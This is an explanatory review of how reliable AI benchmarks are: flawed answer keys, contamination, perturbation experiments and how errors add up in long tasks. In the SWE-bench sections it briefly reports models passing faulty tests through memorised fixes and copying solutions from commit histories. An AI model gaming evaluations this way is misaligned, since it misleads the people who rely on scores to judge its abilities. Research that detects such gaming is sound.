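In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined whether models that score 95 percent on easy tests have mastered them. They gave several leading models 3,662 questions from 15 older benchmarks, mostly on arithmetic, logic and reading. For 14 of the benchmarks, they inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They relabelled every question in the other benchmark, which is about images. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One contradictory question, from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, mentioned ten cattle stalls and then twenty. The researchers call the cleaned tests "platinum" benchmarks.

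On eight of the 14 text benchmarks, faulty questions caused more than half of the models' apparent errors. The share was 77 percent on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, but only 10 percent on Winograd, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, and 5 percent on MMLU's high school mathematics. Two of the three logic tests had no faulty questions, because programs generated them.

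The remaining errors were real model mistakes, some of them on very simple questions. None of the 24 model versions tested answered every question correctly. In one item, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most models said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

Some of the mistakes followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models often named the first. In one division problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. Vendrow and colleagues generated new questions of both types to test whether the errors recurred. The three models failed more than 85 percent of the questions about events, and Claude made the rounding error in 20 percent of problems whose answer was a prime number.

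These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may no longer make these mistakes. But in May 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed one GSM8K question. The question is something of a trick question that people also get wrong, and the article's author thinks such cases are getting harder to find.

Models can also score above the limit that flawed questions would seem to set, as they did on GSM8K. Vendrow and colleagues put its error rate at 5 percent in the text, but according to their table they removed 26 of the 300 sampled questions and relabelled one, which is 9 percent. If models never gave the expected answer to a flawed question, they could score at most 91 percent, yet the average model scored about 97 percent on the original sample. It made 10.1 errors before the cleaning and 5.2 afterwards, so it must have given the expected answer to about 22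 of the 27 flawed questions. Either most of these questions had an obvious intended answer or the models had seen the answers in training, and these counts can't show which.

### GPQA Diamond

Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra's 96.3 percent as the top score on GPQA Diamond, which means the model missed about seven of the 198 questions.

That is also the number of questions that *FindTheFlaws* (2025) marked as unreliable. Experts, most of them with doctorates in the relevant fields, reviewed the questions and their solutions. They disagreed with the question's author in seven cases, and for several of these, one of GPQA's original reviewers had also had doubts. If the answer key is wrong on all seven, a model that answered every question correctly would score 96.5 percent, and GPT-6 Astra has practically reached that score. But the matching counts don't show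 that the model missed those same seven questions.

Models' answers are only a rough guide to which answer keys are wrong. On two questions in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), all seven model runs gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers checked one of these questions and two others by hand, and found independent evidence of a wrong key only for that one. Of the other two, one was ambiguous and one listed the same wrong option twice, which would not necessarily prevent a model from choosing the correct option. The researchers warn that models may agree on a wrong answer because they share a gap in knowledge or misread a question in the same way.

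### Humanity's Last Exam

The questions in Humanity's Last Exam had to be too hard for the leading models of the time, a requirement that also favors questions with wrong answer keys. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the experts checking the questions spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to verify the answer fully. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, compared the answers in chemistry and biology with published literature and judged about 29 percent of them wrong or misleading. The exam's makers then ran their own check and put the error rate at 18 percent on a similar set of questions, or 25 percent under a stricter rule closer to FutureHouse's.

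*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several leading models attempted it eight times. Reviewers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, then made the decisions and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for the faulty ones, which led to 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain because settling them would need outside authorities, unstated assumptions or expertise that the reviewers lacked.

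One of the corrected questions is about speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. It asks how often the larger model should accept the proposals if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100 percent of the time, because graphics chips introduce small rounding differences. The revised answer is exactly 100 percent, which is right in theory, but the rounding differences do occur on real hardware.

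Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so less than 46 percent of the exam had a wrong answer key. In the published results, GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions with a revised wording or answer and 10.0 points on the whole exam, which implies that those questions make up about 26 percent of it. Most of the other models' results imply about the same share. These figures cover only the questions without images.

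If none of those questions was answerable in its original form, the highest achievable score on the original exam would be about 74 percent, or lower if some of the uncertain questions are also wrong. The actual limit is probably a little higher, because models matched the key on 8 to 20 percent of those questions before they were revised. The leading score of 65 percent on the original exam is therefore closer to the maximum than it appears.

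The size of the gains calls for some caution. Grok 4.1 Fast scores 43 percent on the revised questions but 29 percent on the whole revised exam, so for that model the revised questions are much easier than the others. Perhaps the questions that experts could repair were already easier. The repairs may also favor the answers that models tend to give, since the reviewers saw model answers. Zhai and colleagues say that they used these answers only as supporting evidence and that experts made the final decisions.

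Part of the team works on Alibaba's Qwen models, two of which the team tested. The results table covers only one of them, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Its gain of 8.2 points is in line with the other models' gains, so there is no sign that the revision favoured it. Scores on the original exam had understated what all the models could do, but the corrections left their ranking essentially unchanged.

### SWE-bench Verified

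Three engineers had approved each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. When progress slowed at around 80 percent, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 percent of the 138 had serious faults:

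| Fault | Share of audited problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a specific implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name doesn't appear in the description. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails immediately.

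The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If no model could legitimately solve any of them and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and correctly dated it to a particular release of the software. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. These findings are direct evidence that memorisation helped models pass faulty tests on this benchmark.

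### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a coding benchmark. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and AI agents investigated each one several times. A researcher then made the final judgement and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each suspicious task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 percent.

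The best score is ten points above the ceiling of about 70 percent expected with 30 percent of the tasks broken. This is partly because some broken tasks have tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers identified this as the most common problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent-assisted review. If these tasks were not counted as broken, the ceiling would be about 75 percent based on the engineers' count and 77 percent based on the agent-assisted review.

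The best score is still above both figures, possibly because some models guessed the hidden requirements correctly or because the reviewers were too strict. Cheating may also have raised the score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

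*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. Despite the paper's title, this estimate is lower than OpenAI's, partly because it leaves out tasks whose only flaw is that they are too easy to pass. It would put the highest achievable score between 76 and 85 percent, which is compatible with the best score so far.

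### Faults that audits miss

An audit limited to suspicious items can miss many faults. In Land and Bikel's data, 81 percent of the 874 flagged items were faulty, or about 700. Only 3 percent of the other 18,300 or so items were faulty, but that adds roughly 550 more. Vendrow and colleagues say their error counts are lower bounds because they never looked at text questions that every model was marked as answering correctly. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which used statistical flags to guide expert review of nine benchmarks, found that no single method detects every invalid question.

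Checking only failures also biases corrected scores upwards, because it removes answer keys that wrongly failed a model but doesn't look for passes that should have been failures. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of their objections concerned code quality, which the benchmark isn't meant to measure, so not all of the rejected changes were false passes, but an audit of failures would have missed any that were.

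Estimates of error rates can also change greatly as checks become more thorough. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of FrontierMath's problems. In May 2026, it reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure, a month later, was 42 percent.

Expert reviewers also disagree and make mistakes. Gema and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, to measure how well three reviewers agreed on whether a question was faulty. Kappa was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. Vendrow and colleagues rechecked 100 of the same mathematics questions and agreed on all but one, where an MMLU-Redux expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

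These errors matter more for comparing models when scores are close. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, removing 140 flagged questions widened the average gap between two ways of answering only from 4.1 to 4.4 points. But near saturation, one or two bad items can determine which leading model comes first, as *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) points out.

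## Experiments on tasks that look solved

An audit can confirm that an answer key is right, but it can't show whether a high score comes from real skill, contamination or training on similar problems. Researchers try to tell these apart by changing one feature of a test, such as the numbers in a word problem, and measuring how much the score falls.

### What each explanation predicts

If contamination produced the high score, a model should score lower on new problems of the same type and difficulty, and scores should fall most for the models that memorized the old problems best. Asking an old problem again should barely lower scores, because the memorized answer is still correct.

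Training on similar problems is harder to detect. A developer can generate practice problems in the style of a test without copying any of its questions. A model trained this way should do well on new problems of the same type but worse when a change breaks the usual pattern. For instance, most school word problems require every number given, so a model that has learned to use them all will make mistakes when one is irrelevant.

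A model with the skill itself should lose points only when a change makes the problem harder for anyone.

| Change | Contamination | Training on similar problems | Real skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same type | clear drop | little or no drop | little or no drop |
| Old problems with new names and numbers | clear drop | little or no drop | drop only if the sums get harder |
| Old problems with an irrelevant sentence | drop if the model no longer recognises the problem | clear drop | little or no drop |
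| The same problem asked again | little or no drop | occasional slips | occasional slips |

These predictions overlap in practice. A model can memorise some items and work out the others, and people also acquire skills by practising on similar problems.

### Newly written problems

Many of these experiments use GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems, because each problem has a single numerical answer and is easy to alter. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's problems tended to have larger drops (rank correlation of about 0.6), as one would expect from contamination.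 The scores of the leading models at the time dropped little or not at all.

Even the largest of these drops is small compared with a high score. A model that falls from 80 to 72 percent still solves new problems at 90 percent of its rate on the old ones. So contamination inflated some GSM8K scores, but it can't explain most of a high score. GSM1k can't distinguish real skill from practice on similar problems, since either would let a model do well on new problems of a familiar type.

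### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested consistently scored lower on the 5,000 new versions than on the 100 originals, which the researchers took as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the 25 models, all open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their analysis accounted for all versions of a template sharing its difficulty. Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant difference between the originals and the new versions. Chance alone would produce about one such result.

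The other 12 models' scores may also have dropped. With only 100 original problems, a score of 90 percent has a standard error of up to 3 points, so a real drop of 4 or 5 points could easily go undetected.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, which made the sums somewhat harder, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had stated that the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Harder sums would also explain why so many models' scores dropped together, even if none of the models had memorised anything.

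The eight models then took the test again with different prompts. The original prompt included eight worked examples in GSM8K's usual style, and the researchers rewrote these in four ways, two in ordinary language and two as Python code. For five models, the drop lost its significance with all four new prompts. The causes seem to differ from model to model:

- phi-2 no longer had a drop when it could write code and leave the calculation to a computer, so its weakness was probably arithmetic.
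- gemma-2-9b and Mathstral 7B had a drop only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not explain it. The researchers found no explanation for these two except patterns learned from the training data.
- Llama 3 8B gave many empty answers when the worked examples changed, and its accuracy fell sharply. The disappearance of its drop says little, since it now did badly on the old problems too.

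So a design that many people took as evidence of memorisation gives fairly clear evidence of it for two small models out of 20.

### Irrelevant sentences

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested a variant with an added clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In their best-known example, someone picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five, although small kiwis still count. Adding one such clause cut accuracy by up to 65 percent. Larger numbers can't explain this drop, and the mistake is what one would expect from a model that has learned to use every number in a problem.

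Some later models are much less easily distracted. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used a language model to rewrite the same 100 problems in various ways. After automatic checks, 4,473 altered problems remained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with more weight on problems whose text changed more.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
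|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing errors and noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, stayed within three points of their original scores on everything except conflicting instructions. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, lost more than 20 points when the problem contained extra text. Oddly, the same text did no harm to Phi-4-mini, which is much weaker overall, so being easily distracted isn't simply a matter of low ability.

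The older and newer results are not quite comparable. Golsefid kept an added sentence only if an automatic judge agreed that it was irrelevant, which may have favoured sentences that are easy to ignore, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted clauses that seemed relevant. o4-mini's result is therefore good evidence that it can handle ordinary irrelevant sentences, but weaker evidence that it would pass the kiwi test.

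The conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion to use the wrong operation to a fake order from an administrator. I hesitate to call this a test of arithmetic, since a model that obeys the order may be able to solve the problem.

Golsefid also changed some problems so that they had no answer. When essential information was missing, the models objected in 92 to 95 percent of cases. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, the three stronger models objected in only 7 or 8 percent of cases and otherwise worked out a number, while Phi-4-mini objected in 47 percent. Every prompt asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, but the models still objected to missing information. Practice on similar problems would explain the failure to object to impossible premises well, because school problems rarely have them and a model can score highly without checking for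 them.

### Reworded premises

Newer models aren't always more consistent than older ones. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses puzzles about which things are in front of or behind others. It replaces some premises with their converse, which has the same meaning. For example, "Ana is in front of Ben" would become "Ben is behind Ana".

| Version of the puzzles | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
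|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Original, sent again | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Premises in a different order | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Half of the premises reworded | 90.3% | 84.8% |
| All premises reworded | 84.1% | 82.4% |

Sending the same prompt twice, as a control, changed accuracy by less than a point, and a new order made just as little difference. Full rewording lowered accuracy by 9 points for GPT-4.1 and almost 12 for GPT-5. Both models may be more used to one phrasing than the other. The rewording may also add a small step if a model has to turn the premises around before combining them, in which case part of the drop reflects real difficulty.

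Changing the symbols in a puzzle seems to matter less. *INDUCTION* (2026) replaced the usual letters in 30 logic problems with invented words such as "Blorp". Gemini 3's correct answers fell from 12 to 10, while GPT-5.2's rose from 20 to 22. Thirty problems are too few to detect a modest effect, but neither model depended heavily on the familiar letters.

### Consistency and task performance

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that models become consistent on a task as they get good at it. They gave nine open models 100 items from each of six datasets and presented each item in 24 ways. The 24 versions combined two wordings of the prompt, two or four solved examples, two settings for randomness, and three levels of noise, such as tabs in place of spaces. A model counted as consistent on an item only if it gave the same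 answer all 24 times.

Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variation in consistency. On IMDB, where models judge whether a film review is positive, accuracy was 95 to 97 percent and consistency was 81 to 94 percent. Both were much lower on harder tests such as GPQA.

This link is partly arithmetic. If a model averages 99 percent over the 24 versions, it must answer at least 76 percent of the items correctly in every version. At 97 percent the minimum is only 28 percent, so the average alone does not guarantee the IMDB results. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare those results with the 33 to 54 percent that independent errors would produce. That standard is easy to beat, because models tend to fail the same items repeatedly. IMDB and BoolQ, the two datasets that looked saturated, also have only two possible answers, so repeated answers are more likely to agree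 than on a test with ten options.

The researchers conclude that consistency depends mainly on the task and much less on the model, though their data include an exception. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78 percent of the items and the smaller one on 56 percent. Two models with nearly the same score on a saturated task can therefore differ considerably in reliability.

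Ashury-Tahan and colleagues see little sign of contamination, which they would expect to show up as high scores on the original version and lower scores on paraphrases. But they paraphrased the prompt template once for each dataset and left the questions themselves alone. A model that had memorised a question would still have recognised it in most versions. Rewording the questions is a tougher check, and it did lower MMLU scores in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*

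### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a test of consistency on simple questions on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Of the prompts, 316 include an image and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

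The prompts form 136 families of four, each with one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the main score, family pass⁴, requires a model to answer all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in total. The models had no web search and could not run code.

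Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered correctly on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts and, given four attempts, succeeded at least once on every family. Their strict scores averaged 85.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, at 92.4 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 73.7 percent, and the weakest model 18.6 percent.

The five best models score within about two points of each other on single attempts, but their strict scores span 12 points. With 136 families, the standard error of a score near 90 percent is about 2.5 points, so the gap between first and fifth on the strict score is unlikely to be chance.

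The errors also cluster. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 percent of single attempts. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70 percent of the families (0.978^16). The actual figure was 92.4 percent, so most of its errors must come from a few families that it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

Contamination is unlikely to explain the high scores on single attempts, since the researchers wrote new seed questions and keep 432 of the 544 prompts private. It is unlikely to explain the failures either. A model that solves a question on one attempt and misses it on the next can solve it, but not reliably. Faulty answer keys are unlikely to be a major cause of the failures, because the five best models all reached the expected answers at least once.

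The exam does not show how often models fail simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This filter excluded questions that the models never miss, but ones they rarely miss could pass. If errors were independent, a question that each model answers correctly 97 percent of the time would have a 46 percent chance of passing. Google is running a contest until 15 December to collect more everyday questions that models get wrong. If later editions include such questions, scores on those editions won't be comparable with the present ones.

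Faisal reports that human raters answered 90.8 percent of these questions correctly on a single attempt, and that every seed question required correct answers from at least three of its four raters. The best models score higher than the raters on single attempts. Faisal gives no human baseline for the strict score, which would require people to answer whole families of questions repeatedly.

The results of Humanity's First Exam are very similar to those of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, although the exam seems to contradict their claim that robustness is "effectively achieved" as models approach high performance. On IMDB, models with 95 to 97 percent accuracy were consistent on 81 to 94 percent of the items over 24 versions. On Humanity's First Exam, models with 96 to 98 percent accuracy passed 80 to 92 percent of the families over 16 attempts. The two measures differ, since a model can be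 consistently wrong on IMDB, but in both studies models with at least 95 percent accuracy were unreliable on 6 to 20 percent of the items or families. That may be fine for sorting film reviews, but it is a serious problem for an agent that has to get every step right without supervision.

The failures are also concentrated in visual perception, which accounts for 73 percent of the wrong answers, though only 58 percent of the prompts have an image. Rojas reports that the two largest groups of errors are misjudged positions, directions or paths (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23 percent). Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols.

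## Experiments that vary length, nesting and format

Unlike perturbation tests, some experiments deliberately make problems harder by adding steps, deeper nesting or unfamiliar notation while keeping the rules the same. Many researchers take a gradual fall in accuracy as a sign of a real but imperfect skill, and a sudden collapse as a sign that the model never had a general method. The second inference is risky because small, steady errors can also produce an accuracy curve that appears to drop suddenly.

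### Nesting and width

*StrucText-Eval* (Gu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to generate questions about structured text in eight formats: JSON, YAML, XML, CSV tables, Markdown, LaTeX, Org (a markup language from the Emacs text editor) and a custom notation for trees. The program builds a tree with a chosen depth (levels of nesting) and width (branches at each node). It then fills the tree with meaningless strings, writes it out in one of the formats and calculates the answer to a question about it.

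One sample item in the tree notation has 84 lines, each giving one branch, such as "o->p". The model has to find the path from the root to node z. The relevant lines are "o->p", "p->v" and "v->z", so the answer is "o->p->v->z". In other items, the model has to copy out the most deeply nested record in a JSON file or count the table rows that meet a condition.

Meaningless strings make contamination unlikely, but some questions are flawed. One item asks how many people "work with salary more than 516275". Only one person in the table has a higher salary, and the table lists that person as retired. The expected answer is one, but a careful reader could answer zero. A sample YAML item asks about structural errors, but the supposed error seems to be a field with no value, which YAML allows.

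The hard part of the benchmark has 232 items for each of nine combinations of depth and width. The table shows the items' average length in characters.

| | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 573 | 614 | 663 |
| Depth 2 | 992 | 2,108 | 3,866 |
| Depth 3 | 5,036 | 32,428 | 102,531 |

The average length of expected answers also grows, from 22 characters to 7,411, so an experiment that seems to vary nesting varies length far more. A fairer test of nesting would compare groups of similar length, such as depth 2 with width 3 and depth 3 with width 1.

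Scores fell for all models as depth and width increased. With the plain prompt, Qwen2-72B averaged 79 percent across the eight formats on the standard items, which are all short, and 42.5 percent on the hard set. Four of the nine hard groups are about as short as the standard items. If the model also averaged 79 percent on those four, it averaged only about 13 percent on the other five. This estimate is rough because the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the text, the same model's hard score is 65.0. The paper's headline drop, from 74.9 to 45.8 percent, compares two different models with different prompts.

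The human score of 92.6 percent on the hard set comes from three of the researchers, who each answered the same 500 questions in about 17 hours, or two minutes per question. Nobody can read 100,000 characters in two minutes, so they presumably searched the text on the longest items. Their advantage over models was largest on tasks that involve copying passages. On counting and joining tables, GPT-4 scored above 88 percent, close to the human level. Much of the gap between people and models may therefore come from having to reproduce long passages accurately.

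### Carrying out a long plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that came closer to varying length alone, because the model doesn't have to make its own plan or use outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. In each turn, the model gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the total is 40 and "apple" stands for −12, the correct reply is 28.

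The first test used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, a model's chance would not fall to 50 percent until about turn 69.

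The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation went on. This could happen because long inputs are harder to process, or because having its own earlier mistakes in the input makes a model more likely to make new ones. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy on turn 100.

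The experiments found both effects. Smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1 even when the history contained no errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with an error-free history, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

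The researchers also gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without reasoning first, even very large models could not get past six words. With reasoning, the results were very different:

| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 steps |
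| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

The last column assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. If so, all four models would score at least 99.8 percent on a test of single steps, but their scores on the long lists are easy to tell apart. Addition is a favourable case, though, because a model can add the numbers in any order and check parts of the sum separately, which many long tasks don't allow.

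### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known claim of a collapse comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which used puzzles of adjustable size, especially the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

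Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy dropped to nearly zero on larger puzzles. Around the same point they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at roughly the same size. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

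Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the design of the experiments explained the results. One clearly correct objection was that the models scored zero for failing to solve versions of the River Crossing puzzle that have no solution. In this puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those sizes, but this did little for the models' results, since most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

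Lawsen also argued that long solutions exceeded output limits. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full solution for 12 disks but not 13. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models end their answers early even when they have room to continue, and some outputs did include a note that the answer was being cut off to keep it short.

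Early stopping can't explain illegal moves, however. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for puzzles with up to eight disks, and none of their answers was cut off.

In his last test, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. He took this as evidence that their reasoning was intact, but the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall from training. The result does show that the models knew a correct method. Listing the moves tests a different ability, carrying out the method without error, which matters for long tasks.

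*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) supports this reading. It describes a system that completed the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake by splitting it into more than a million single moves and choosing each move by a vote among the model's repeated answers. Each move is evidently easy for a model on its own, so the difficulty lies in making long sequences of moves reliably. However, the system's designers supplied the division into steps, so its success is only weak evidence of whether a model could organise the work itself.

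Later models still have limits on such puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine adjustable puzzles such as Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi. They report that accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell abruptly, often by more than 50 percent, at a point that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so the study doesn't show where the limits are for the leading models of late 2026.

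### Steady errors that look like a collapse

A model's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi can appear to collapse even when its method stays the same, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model with a constant 99.5 percent chance of getting each move right would solve the puzzle 73 percent of the time with six disks, 28 percent with eight and less than 1 percent with ten. Utsho and colleagues expected a model that truly reasons to get worse gradually and one that relies on shortcuts to collapse, but a sharp drop in success plotted against the number of disks isn't enough to distinguish them.

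They define the collapse point as the point where accuracy falls most steeply, which doesn't help either, because every falling curve has a steepest part.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a more detailed account of how small errors add up. To choose the next token, a language model weighs the earlier tokens by their relevance, a mechanism called attention. Raju and Netrapalli assume that these weights are always slightly off, that the inaccuracies build up over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. From this they derive a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers: r, the rate of noise, and q, the number of directions in which a plausible error can go. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

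accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. Here is what it predicts when r is 0.0001, next to a model with independent errors that has the same accuracy at a length of 100:

| Length of task | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays almost perfect for a while and then falls quickly. Someone who tested only lengths of 50 and 200 would see accuracy drop from 98 to 22 percent and might well call it a collapse.

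Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to list the first c moves for ten disks. The disks had random labels, so a memorised solution was useless, and the prompt gave a simple rule for finding the disk to move at each step. Accuracy still dropped sharply as c grew, in line with the formula. The same held for most of the other tasks, including reversing lists and multiplying numbers. The assumption that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate did not fit the data well.

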